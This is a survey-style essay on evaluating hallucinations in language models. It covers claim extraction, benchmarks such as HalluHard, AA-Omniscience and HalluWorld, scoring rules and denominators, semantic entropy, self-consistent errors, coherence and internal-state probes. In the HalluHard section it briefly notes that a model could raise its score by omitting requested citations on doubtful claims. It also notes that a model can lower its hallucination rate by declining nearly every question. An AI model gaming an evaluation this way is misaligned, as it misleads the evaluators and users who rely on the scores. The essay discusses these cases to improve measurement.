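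Splitting a text can remove the context that a claim needs. If a response contains the sentence "If the new line has opened, the journey takes two hours", an extractor may keep only the two-hour journey and lose the condition. Fan and colleagues describe a similar problem with code. If a response defines a function and then uses it, a checker that takes only the line using the function and searches the web for its name finds nothing and reports an invented function. For coding questions, Fan and colleagues therefore give the judge the whole response and count the responses that contain at least one invented package, import or function call.

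An extractor also determines which claims are scored. HalluHard's extractor keeps only claims that come with a reference, so it misses invented details that have no citation. A model could improve its score by leaving citations off the claims it doubts, even though it was instructed to include them.

Fan and colleagues check up to five randomly chosen claims from each response. They argue that this keeps the comparison fair when some models write fewer and less informative claims than others. The sampling stops long responses from dominating the total, but it still estimates the *share* of a response's claims that fail, so a model that makes five cautious claims will score better than one that makes the same five and adds ten useful but riskier ones.

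Some true claims have no published source, so better search software can't confirm them. Suppose the response adds that the 11:30 usually leaves from platform 4. Regular passengers know this, but no web page records it. The right label is "unknown", but a checker that tests only whether the search results support the claim will treat it like a false platform number. Obscure subjects have more claims like this, so a model's measured hallucination rate on them can be higher than its true rate.

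Requiring citations makes claims easier to check, because the checker has a particular document to examine. But a true claim can then count as a hallucination, for example when a model remembers a medical guideline correctly but attributes it to the wrong document. HalluHard therefore measures faithfulness to the sources that a model cites, and its hallucination rates are not the share of false statements.

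### What web search improves

HalluHard has 950 opening questions. There are 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Many of them require obscure knowledge. Half of the research questions, for example, come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. A language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions based on the replies, so each conversation has three turns. To save money, Fan and colleagues tested 100 opening questions in each of the first three subjects and all 200 in coding. The hallucination rates for two leading models of early 2026, in per cent, were:

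| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Coding | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Web search halved the average for Opus, but Opus's coding rate and GPT's legal rate rose slightly. The averages are hard to interpret because they combine three percentages of claims with a percentage of whole coding responses, and a long response has more chances to contain an error than a single claim does.

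For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report how often the reference itself was wrong, as when a model cited an invented paper. With web search, that rate fell from 28.1% to 6.4% of claims for GPT and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus. Subtracting these figures from the overall research rates gives the share of claims that cited a real paper but misreported its content. With search, this share halved for Opus, from 45.4% to 22.6%, but barely changed for GPT, from 47.2% to 46.2%.

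Fan and colleagues suggest two reasons. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from their search results. Claude also cited encyclopaedic pages more often, while GPT retrieved more research papers. Opus's advantage may therefore come partly from citing sources that were easier to read.

Where the questions required citations, hallucination rates rose in later turns. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later. This is propagation across a conversation, in which the model's invented citation becomes part of its input. In coding, however, the rate fell, which Fan and colleagues attribute to follow-up questions that moved from building a whole program to fixing one function. If the follow-ups in the other subjects asked for finer detail, they could have raised the rate even without any earlier mistake. To separate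 the effect of earlier mistakes from that of the follow-up questions, an evaluator could correct the first reply before asking the same follow-up.

### Short answers and what to divide by

Checking is much simpler when every question has one short answer. The evaluator needs only an answer key and doesn't have to extract claims or search for evidence. But questions stop being informative once they are easy for models. GPT-5-thinking with web search answers 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly, and an estimated 3% of the benchmark is faulty, so more than half of the model's remaining errors could be due to faults in the benchmark.

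Harder questions bring in abstention, and with it a choice that can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 85 |
| Wrong | 10 | 12 |
| Abstained | 30 | 3 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 10% | 12% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 14.3% | 12.4% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 25% | 80% |

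Model A looks slightly better if the evaluator divides by all questions, slightly worse if the evaluator divides by answers given, and far better by the last measure. Published benchmarks use different denominators under the same name. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), one of the "hallucination rates" divides by answers given. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, divide by the questions that a model did not answer correctly:

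hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Here *i* is the number of incorrect answers, *p* the number of partly correct ones and *a* the number of abstentions.

A user who wants to know how likely an answer is to be wrong needs the error rate among the answers the model gave. AA-Omniscience instead measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one. Model B lacked the right answer 15 times and gave a wrong one 12 times, so it usually guesses in that situation, even though its answers are right slightly more often than Model A's.

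That measure can also worsen when a model improves. If model B learned the answer to one of the three questions it had declined, it would still make 12 mistakes, but the denominator would fall to 14 questions, so its hallucination rate would rise from 80% to 86%. An evaluator should therefore publish the raw counts of right, partly right, wrong and declined answers, so readers can calculate whichever rate they need.

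### Making guesses unprofitable

Kalai and colleagues argue that separate hallucination tests won't change how developers train models while the main benchmarks still reward guessing. They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions for each question on those benchmarks. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points.

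If a model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The result is positive when *p* is greater than *t*, negative when it is smaller, and zero when they are equal. Since abstaining earns zero, a model maximises its score by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold. With a threshold of 75%, for example, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that is 90% likely to be right gains 0.6 points on average by answering, and one that is 60% likely loses 0.6. Ordinary scoring is the case where *t* = 0.

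If a wrong answer loses *k* points, model A scores 60 − 10*k* and model B scores 85 − 12*k*. A is therefore preferable only when *k* is above 12.5, which corresponds to a threshold of about 93%. This assumes that neither model changes its answers, but a model that could judge its own chances of being right would abstain more often if the instructions stated such a high threshold.

Many models can't accurately judge their chances of being right, and a scoring rule that penalizes wrong answers reveals this problem but doesn't fix it. Suppose a model estimates an 80% chance of being right on each question in a group but gets only 40% of them right. With a confidence threshold of 50%, where a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses one, the model answers every question and loses an average of 0.2 points per question. A developer who sees the low score still has to find out whether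 the model lacks knowledge or misjudges what it knows.

### Results on AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience is a short-answer benchmark that penalizes models for wrong answers. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Another model wrote them from authoritative publications, and the developers kept questions that were hard for current models. For example, on a question that requires the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect. The tested models have no tools and are instructed to answer only if they are confident.

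Jackson and colleagues calculate the main score as the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. A wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, which corresponds to a 50% confidence threshold in Kalai and colleagues' rule. The word "confident" doesn't specify that threshold. A model that takes it to mean 90% will decline questions it would get right 70% of the time, giving up an average of 0.4 points on each. Differences between models' scores may therefore partly reflect how they interpret "confident".

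When the benchmark came out in November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5, on its high-effort setting, shared the highest accuracy, at 39%. Their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%, so their net scores were about 0 and −10. Claude 4.1 Opus was less accurate, at 36%, but had the highest net score, 4.8. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, which is the score a program would get by declining every question.

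Scores have risen steeply since then. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), the company behind the benchmark, released version 1.1, which removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, added new ones and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. These changes lowered scores by an average of 2 points, and Claude Opus 5.5 led with 48. On the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. Because the new version lowered scores on average, easier questions can't explain the rise from 4.8 to 67 in about a year.

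The leaderboard also shows how far the measures can diverge. Fable 5.2's score implies that it answered 12% of the questions incorrectly. Only 21% of its answers were not fully correct, so its hallucination rate is about 57%, or between 51% and 63% after allowing for rounding. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third with 8%, and Artificial Analysis listed the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B first with 1% on an older version of the leaderboard. A model can achieve a low rate by declining to answer almost every question, so the rate is of little use without the model's accuracy.

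Artificial Analysis also includes the benchmark in its Intelligence Index. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, accuracy makes up 10% of the index, and 100% minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. Model B would earn 8.5 points for accuracy and 1 for its 80% hallucination rate. If it correctly answered one of the questions it had declined, it would earn 8.6 and 0.7, so its total would fall from 9.5 to 9.3 even though it made no additional mistakes. The same would happen to Fable 5.2, given its figures. The net score doesn't have this fault, because an additional right answer always raises it.

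The 3,000 scored questions in Version 1.1 are private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them, deliberately or not. A separate public set gives almost the same results, with a correlation of 0.991 between public and private scores across 86 models. Artificial Analysis adjusted the public set to match the private one, so this correlation is a baseline for later models, not evidence that leaks don't matter. If a later model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, training on the public questions would be a likely cause.

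Benchmarks of real facts also test something different from benchmarks of invented ones. Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions about artworks and research papers, some obscure and others nonexistent, using the same wording for both. Models usually struggled with the obscure items but were more likely to abstain on the invented ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that the few traces an obscure item leaves in the training data are enough to encourage a guess. HalluLens, which asks about nonexistent things, may therefore make models look more cautious than they are about obscure real ones.

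### Errors that users report

The developers of HalluHard and AA-Omniscience chose difficult questions, so neither benchmark shows how often people encounter hallucinations in ordinary use. AI companies can also study their own users' conversations. The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, gives the model's results on cases that users had flagged. OpenAI used the same kind of test in two October reports, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

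Flagged cases have the advantage of coming from real people who cared about the answers, but users can flag only what they notice. A traveller who follows the two-hour plan will miss the start of the meeting and may well complain. If the traveller instead takes the 11:30 because of an invented weekday restriction, they arrive on time and have no reason to complain. Complaints will therefore include few cases where ungrounded reasoning led to a right answer, and few false claims that readers found convincing.

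Such a collection can't show the share of all replies that contain a hallucination either, since it leaves out the replies that nobody flagged. It is better suited to comparing models on the same cases, but the comparison can overstate a new model's improvement. Suppose an old model answers a group of questions wrongly half the time, at random, and users flag the failures. If the developer gives the flagged questions to the same model again, it will get about half of them right. A new model that was no better would therefore appear to have fixed half the errors. The developer can avoid this by rerunning the old model on the flagged questions and comparing the new model with that second result.

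A random sample of conversations would give an overall rate. The evaluator would then have to extract and check the claims, but many claims in private conversations, such as what a colleague said in a meeting, have no public evidence.

### Worlds where the rules supply the labels

An evaluator can avoid searching for evidence by asking about a world whose complete state a program stores, such as a chess game. Suppose White has a rook on e1, Black has a king on e8, and the squares between them are empty. The rules and the position establish that "Black is in check" is true and "Black may castle now" is false. "Black will resign" stays unknown because the rules and the position don't determine whether it is true.

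Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) built the *HalluWorld* benchmark on this idea, using their definition of hallucination as a false claim about a stated reference. It has 350 questions about chess, 839 about *gridworlds* (small maps of rooms with doors, objects and hazards) and 529 about sessions on a Linux computer. For chess, they took positions from real puzzles and played 14 random legal moves so that models couldn't rely on remembered games. A chess program then worked out facts such as whether a piece was defended or a possible move would give check.

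With reasoning on, GPT-5.5 answered only 0.3% of the chess questions wrongly (one error in about 350), while Claude Opus 4.6 answered 24.7% wrongly. When the researchers added a one-line text description of the position with two pieces swapped, contradicting the board in the same prompt, GPT-5.5's error rate rose to 4.0%. Because the researchers created this conflict, the evaluator knows which source is right, whereas that would often be open to dispute when a model follows a bad source on the open web.

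Gridworlds allow other changes of this kind. When Liu and colleagues drew the maps in text characters instead of listing their objects, GPT-4o's error rate doubled from 6.8% to 13.6%. In a level that tested cause and effect, Claude Opus 4.6 was wrong 28.4% of the time without a notice board and 42.0% with one, even though the board's rules were accurate. Correct evidence can therefore make a model's answers worse, which would be hard to establish in a test where the evidence, question and subject all varied together.

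The certainty comes partly from restricting answers to a yes or no, a number, a location or another fixed choice, so there are no claims to extract. In free prose about the same chess position, a model might write that Black's king is "in some trouble", and the rules don't determine whether that is true. The benchmark also counts miscalculated moves as hallucinations, while Fan and colleagues would classify them as reasoning errors. A low error rate on these questions shows that a model can track a small, fully described world, which is only part of what it needs to summarise a court case.

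The Linux questions are the most realistic. Liu and colleagues took them from records of an AI agent working on 110 software tasks, each tens of thousands of characters long. GPT-5.5 got 5.9% of all the Linux questions wrong, but 23.1% of those where the correct answer was that the record did not contain enough information to decide. These percentages imply that in 24 of its 31 errors, it should have said that it could not tell. Its error rate on the gridworld questions about missing information was 0.1%. A model that recognises an unseen room in a simple map may still fail to recognise when a question cannot be answered from a long computer log.

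The labels for these questions are less certain than those for chess. GPT-5.4 wrote the questions using records of how the files had changed, and rated whether each had a clear answer. The computer's state determines whether a file exists, but not whether a 50,000-character log contains enough information to tell. If GPT-5.4 overlooked a relevant line, the benchmark would count a correct answer as a hallucination. Faulty labels probably don't explain all of the 23.1%, since GPT-5.5's error rate on the same questions fell to 15.7% when it used more reasoning. People would have to read the logs to find out how much faulty labels do explain.

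## Using agreement and internal signals without an answer key

An evaluator who has no outside source to check a claim against can still ask the model the same question again. Suppose the traveller has no timetable, and a model gives the journey time from memory as two hours. When the traveller repeats the question, it gives three. The train has only one scheduled journey time, so at least one answer is wrong, though the evaluator doesn't know which.

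If the model instead answers "two hours" ten times in a row, the evaluator learns less than from disagreement, which proves that at least one answer is wrong. The run doesn't show that the model always gives this answer, since a model that said something else a quarter of the time would still answer "two hours" all ten times in about 6% of such runs. Even a model that does always say "two hours" may have learned either a fact or a mistake. Agreement is evidence of truth only if wrong answers would have tended to differ.

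### Comparing repeated answers

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, assumed that they would. If a model has learned about a subject, its answers should repeat the same facts, whereas details it invents should change from one answer to the next. Their method generates one main response and then 20 more to the same prompt, with a setting that makes the wording and content vary. Another model reads each sentence of the main response beside each of the 20 samples and judges whether the sample supports it. The score for sentence *i* is the average of these judgements:

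S(i) = (1/N) Σ xₙ

Here N is the number of samples, and xₙ is 0 if sample *n* supports the sentence, 1 if it doesn't, and 0.5 if the judging model gives no usable reply. If 16 of the 20 samples don't support a sentence and the other 4 do, the sentence scores 0.8.

Manakul and colleagues tested this on 238 encyclopaedia-style passages by GPT-3, mostly about individuals. Human annotators found some inaccuracy in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. On a measure where random scoring gets 73, the method scored 93.4, and the best method based on GPT-3's token probabilities scored 87.5. It did less well at finding seriously wrong sentences in passages that were not wholly invented, scoring 53.2 against 29.7 for random scoring. When the researchers replaced the 20 samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, that figure rose to 65.3. Repeated answers are therefore a weaker substitute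 for evidence when errors are mixed in with facts.

Comparing answers word by word would exaggerate disagreement, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" differ in form but not in meaning. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues extended, groups the answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other. *HalluScan* (2026) gives the version that needs only the text of the answers:

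H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group *k*. Suppose a model answers the question about sotorasib's target ten times, and seven answers name KRAS G12C, two name G12D and one names some other protein. Then

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithms are natural. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give ln 10, or 2.30 nats. Ten identical answers would give 0, even if all ten were false. The entropy also stays at 0.80 if seven answers name the wrong protein and two the right one, because it measures how much the answers differ in meaning, not which are correct.

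Farquhar and colleagues used ten answers per question and tested 30 combinations of models and tasks. Semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy that ignored shared meaning. Some of its mistakes came from how it grouped answers by meaning. For the question of when BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these compatible answers in different groups and flagged them as a confabulation.

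Longer texts require another step because they can differ in what they cover. If a model writes a biography twice, one version may mention family where the other mentions a career, and that difference doesn't show whether either is true. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. Reasoning traces would need the same step, since two sound traces can reach the same answer in different ways.

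*When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) describes three later variants of semantic entropy that take less computation or depend less on sorting answers into distinct groups. Semantic entropy probes estimate the entropy from the model's internal activations in a single pass, which avoids most of the computation needed to generate five or ten extra answers. Kernel language entropy and a nearest-neighbour version use degrees of similarity between answers, so "1998" and "1 October 1998" could count as close instead of different. None of these methods helps when every answer is the same false statement.

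### Errors that every sample repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted such errors in nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models on science and trivia questions. For each question, they took the model's *greedy* answer, which uses the most probable token at every step, and 15 random samples. They called an error self-consistent if the greedy answer was wrong and all 16 answers had the same meaning. As the models grew, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed roughly level or rose slightly. Repeated sampling therefore misses a greater share of the larger models' errors.

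Semantic entropy detected errors that varied between samples with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the four models Tan and colleagues tested. Its AUC for self-consistent errors was 0.36 to 0.54, where guessing gives 0.50. The AUC can fall below 0.50 because some correct answers vary a little between samples while self-consistent errors don't, which makes the errors look more certain than those correct answers.

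The researchers selected errors on which the samples agreed, so a detector that looks for disagreement was bound to miss them. A more informative test uses a detector that doesn't compare samples. When the researchers asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "True", the AUC fell from between 0.67 and 0.85 on varying errors to between 0.53 and 0.75 on self-consistent ones. The boundary between the two kinds of error is also less sharp than the names suggest. A model that gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time will give it in all 15 samples only 46% of the time, so the "inconsistent" group includes some very stable errors.

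A model can be confidently wrong about something it gets right in another setting. To find such cases, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, kept trivia questions that a model answered correctly in all six of its attempts, then asked them again after a different introduction. They used token probabilities and semantic entropy to measure the model's certainty in the answers it now got wrong. In between 10% and 40% of these errors, its certainty was above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

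One of the two introductions describes two students, says that Alice is the smarter one, and has the model answer as Bob, who only needs to pass. This is a doubtful test, because a wrong answer might be a good imitation of a weak student. The other introduction avoids this problem because the user is a child asking for help with a school project, and confident errors appeared there too. For Mistral's instruction-trained model, 36% of the confident errors found with either introduction occurred with both, compared with 8% for randomly chosen errors.

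Repeatedly sampling one prompt does not reveal these errors, but asking the plain question does. An evaluator should therefore vary the wording and context of a question as well as the random seed. *HACK* (2025) also cites studies in which the same model gave both correct and hallucinated answers to different phrasings of one question.

For reasoning traces, this suggests taking a doubtful fact out of the trace and asking about it alone. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, had a larger model find the false step in traces from two small Qwen models and rewrite it as a separate question. In nearly 70% of the traces with hallucinations, the small model had misstated a fact while reasoning but answered the separate question correctly. An evaluator should also regenerate the step in its original context several times. If the model gets a fact right 70% of the time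 in any context, asking again will correct 70% of its errors even though the context didn't cause them.

Hu and colleagues then used agreement as a training signal. For each reasoning step, the model being trained judges whether other attempts at the same problem support, contradict or leave open that step, and consistent steps earn more credit. The method still needs an answer key because it gives more weight to attempts that reached the right answer.

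### The part of an error that sampling can reveal

Statisticians separate an error that stays the same from one that varies. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, apply this to language models:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how far individual answers spread around that average. Suppose the journey takes three hours and three models estimate it many times:

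| Answers in hours | Bias² | Variance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 or 3, equally often | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2, 3 or 4, equally often | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

As Hägele and colleagues note, bias has no meaning without a target to measure it from. An evaluator without the timetable can therefore fill in only the variance column, where the worst model looks best.

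Averaging cannot remove bias either. The researchers collected 320 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to each question in GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and averaged the model's probabilities over groups of different sizes. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, but bias stayed the same. A majority vote among many samples will likewise pick a wrong answer if the model usually gives that answer.

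Sampling is therefore more useful when more of a model's error is variance. Hägele and colleagues found that this share rose with longer reasoning in every model they tested, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini, which favours sampling as a check on long traces. As Qwen3 models grew, the variance share fell on the easiest questions in MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but stayed level or rose on the hardest. Tan and colleagues' results on short factual questions resemble the pattern for easy questions. Together, the two studies suggest that sampling is losing its value faster for simple factual questions than for hard problems that need many steps. However, the trend on the hardest questions was noisy, and both studies used models that are now old.

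### Tests that repeat the question

*Humanity's First Exam*, which Google DeepMind released on 24 November 2026, is one of two recent benchmarks that make repetition part of the score. It uses easy questions, such as simple arithmetic and reading comprehension, and gives credit only if a model answers correctly on every attempt. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with a perfect record on just over 92% of the question families. If one correct attempt had been enough, the top twelve models would all have scored between 99.3% and 100%.

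For the leading models, then, almost all the failures were on questions they sometimes answered correctly. Repeated sampling can in principle reveal this inconsistency without an answer key, but it may take many samples. A model that is right 99% of the time on a question has about a 90% chance of getting it right on all ten of ten attempts, and only a 37% chance on all of a hundred. So an "always right" score means little without the number of attempts.

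In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact reports that it put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and annotated the answers to 22 of them by hand. One of its five criteria was consistency, which means giving materially the same answer over time and when the question is reworded. Full Fact found a handful of clear failures, including one model that abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

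Some of the other errors Full Fact found could pass a consistency check, because a chatbot can repeat them every day. Several models gave a single answer to questions on which the rules differ between the four nations of the UK, and some presented outdated figures or policies as current. The right answer may also change over ten weeks, and a good model should then contradict its earlier answer. Full Fact scores timeliness separately, so its annotators can tell an update from an unexplained reversal, but a program that only compares the answers can't.

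### When agreement is evidence of truth

Philosophers have a long-running dispute about whether coherence is a sign of truth. Coherentists hold that what justifies a belief is how well it fits with a person's other beliefs. Klein and Warfield (1994), in *What Price Coherence?*, objected that making a set of beliefs more coherent can make it less likely to be true. Their example is a detective with strong evidence that a man called Dunnit committed a murder, and a credible witness who saw Dunnit two hundred miles away at the time. The detective then learns that Dunnit has an identical twin, whom the witness must have seen. The beliefs now fit together. But the set contains an extra claim, and adding a claim can never raise the probability that everything in the set is true:

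P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Trenton Merricks replied in 1995 that coherentists are concerned with whether each belief is true, not the whole set. Learning about the twin can make Dunnit's guilt more likely, even though the full story is now less likely to be entirely true.

Later work asked how probable a claim is once several sources have reported it. Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 0.1, and each witness affirms it with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.1 if it is false. The odds start at 1 to 9. Each independent affirmation multiplies them by 0.8/0.1, which is 8:

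| Reports | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 9 | 0.10 |
| One witness | 8 to 9 | 0.47 |
| Two independent witnesses | 64 to 9 | 0.88 |
| Two witnesses, one copying the other | 8 to 9 | 0.47 |

The last two rows describe the same agreement. What differs is whether the second witness could have said something else.

Erik Olsson, in *Against Coherence* (2005), stressed that the witnesses also need some individual credibility. If each is as likely to affirm a falsehood as a truth, every report multiplies the odds by 1, so even a hundred independent witnesses leave the probability at 0.1. Michael Huemer has replied that arguments of this sort define independence too strictly. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), and later Olsson also proved that no general measure of coherence always gives the more probable set of reports the higher score, even when the witnesses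 are independent and partly reliable and other things are equal. Bovens and Hartmann accepted that coherence can rank only some pairs of sets, while Olsson took the result as a reason to reject coherentism.

None of these philosophers was writing about language models, and nobody has measured the probabilities needed to calculate a figure such as 0.88 for repeated samples. The software draws each sample separately, so the samples aren't copies, but one network produces them all, and a mistake it has learned can appear in every one. Tan and colleagues criticise agreement-based detectors for treating consistency as if it implied correctness.

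A different model provides a more independent check. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of the cases where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The Llama model is five times as large, so part of this low overlap may come from its greater knowledge. Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models improve, which would make agreement between two leading models less informative than these older figures suggest.

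### Coherence inside a single trace

An evaluator who has only one trace can check whether its steps agree. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, call a trace *coherent* if its individual steps contain no errors and *valid* if the whole trace is logically sound. By their definitions, a trace must be coherent to be valid, but coherence alone is not enough.

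One of their examples shows that an error may not be visible in any individual step. The task is to find how many of 200 students like basketball or chess, given that 40% like basketball, 30% like chess and 20% like both. The response correctly finds 80 basketball fans and 60 chess fans, then adds them and answers 140. This counts the 40 students who like both twice, so the answer should be 100. Because the two counts and the addition are correct, a reader has to consider what the sum represents to see the mistake.

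Samineni and colleagues tested how training affects coherence by using reinforcement learning on a half-billion-parameter model, rewarding it for correct answers to primary-school maths problems. They then used GPT-4o to label each reasoning trace for false premises, wrongly applied rules, arithmetic mistakes and formatting errors. On problems that only the trained model solved, about 85% of the traces were coherent, compared with 0% before training.

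The zero is an artefact because the researchers scored coherence only where the answer was correct and counted every other case as incoherent, and the untrained model had got all of these problems wrong. For the same reason, the experiment can't support their conclusion that training improves coherence without necessarily producing correct solutions. The labels are also weak, since GPT-4o agreed with human labels on only 57.8% of a test set in which half the responses had no errors. A program that always reported "no error" would have scored 50%.

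Better evidence for the distinction comes from iGSM, the artificial maths problems that a program can check. Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on correct solutions to other problems. It learned to write traces about the wrong quantities, and none of them passed the check. Yet it correctly answered 82% of problems within the range of lengths used in training. It solved nearly all of those with up to four operations and about 20% of those with fifteen, where always answering zero would score about 15%. So on short problems the model could find the answer without a relevant trace, and a reader could not have told this from the answer or the orderly form of the trace.

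Researchers also disagree on what coherence means. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) defines it as whether a step follows naturally for a reader. If a writer leaves out a step, the next one can be incoherent but still valid, because a reader could derive it from the earlier material. That contradicts Samineni and colleagues' rule that validity implies coherence. Two papers that report "coherence" may therefore be measuring different things, such as missing explanation in one and false statements in the other. The survey also cites a benchmark of olympiad problems on which 51.8% of the correct answers had invalid traces.

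Coherence can still help a detector. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) combines three kinds of features from several sampled traces: whether each trace reads as if it has settled on a solution, whether its structure stays coherent as it goes on, and whether separate traces converge on the same vocabulary. It describes the coherence features as weak but useful. A trace that keeps reversing itself is worth checking, but a trace may also read smoothly because it contains no check of its premise.

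### Reading internal states

Probes, such as the prefix-level one for drift, look for signs of error in a model's internal activations instead of its text. A probe needs an answer key only for training, because someone has to label the examples it learns from. An evaluator should therefore ask how well it works on questions unlike those examples.

Tan and colleagues trained probes on the activations at the last token of each answer. They tested them on the dataset used for training and also on the other one, so a probe trained on science questions had to judge trivia. The ranges cover four models and two datasets:

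| AUC | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe, other dataset | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Two models' probes, same dataset | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |
| Two models' probes, other dataset | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

The probes lost accuracy on self-consistent errors, and lost more when the subject changed. They still did far better than semantic entropy on self-consistent errors, so the activations contain some sign of error even when every sample agrees.

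The last two rows come from a method that uses a second model as a verifier. One probe scores the first model's activations, another scores the verifier's activations as it reads the first model's answer, and the method takes a weighted average of the two scores. Part of the gain probably comes from the verifier's greater knowledge. In one test, a 72-billion-parameter verifier checked answers from a 7-billion-parameter model in the same family, and the best weighting gave no weight to the smaller model's probe. The verifier's independence from the first model also seems to help. Of two small verifiers that were about equally accurate alone, the one from a different family than the first model improved the combined score more.

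Other comparisons rank the methods differently. Farquhar and colleagues trained a simpler classifier on internal states, and its average AUC was 0.69, compared with 0.79 for semantic entropy. The classifier did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets under one procedure and found that the results depended on both the task and the model. Access to internal states raised the best achievable performance but didn't reliably improve results. So an evaluator should test a detector on the intended model and task before relying on it.

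Step-by-step reasoning can make hallucinations harder to detect. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, compared detectors with and without prompts for such reasoning. On MMLU, one prompt raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 81% to 92%, but its token probabilities became a weaker sign of error, with AUC falling from 0.80 to 0.76. With another reasoning prompt, a model mentioned "reliable sources" in a wrong answer about Walter Matthau's first film, and its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0. Repeated sampling still produced the correct film in 3 of 15 answers in one test and 1 of 20 in another.

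Across eight detectors and many combinations of model, prompt and dataset, AUC fell with reasoning in 440 of 768 comparisons. That is 57%, not far above the 50% expected by chance if reasoning made no difference. Cheng and colleagues conclude that methods based on agreement are the most robust, but their counts only partly support this. AUC fell in 48 and 56 of 96 comparisons for two such methods, and in 41 for a score based on the model's internal attention. They didn't test trained probes, so the results don't show whether reasoning weakens those too.

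AUC can also fall without reasoning hiding anything. If step-by-step work corrects the errors the model was unsure about, the confident errors remain, and those were always harder to detect. Comparing detectors only on questions the model gets right both with and without reasoning, or wrong both times, would separate the two explanations.

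## Keeping fluent wording from deciding the result

In nearly every test described so far, people label traces and check claims, or model judges do so on a larger scale. If longer or smoother text makes either more likely to accept a false claim, a test of grounding also partly measures how well a model writes.

### How explanations affect people

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in models' answers with the models' own confidence. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions answered by GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o. They read each question and the model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. Most had no expertise in the subject.

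In the first experiment, 122 people saw ordinary explanations. The participants' estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60, little better than guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which participants couldn't see, reached 0.75 to 0.78. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about likely errors that the explanations didn't convey.

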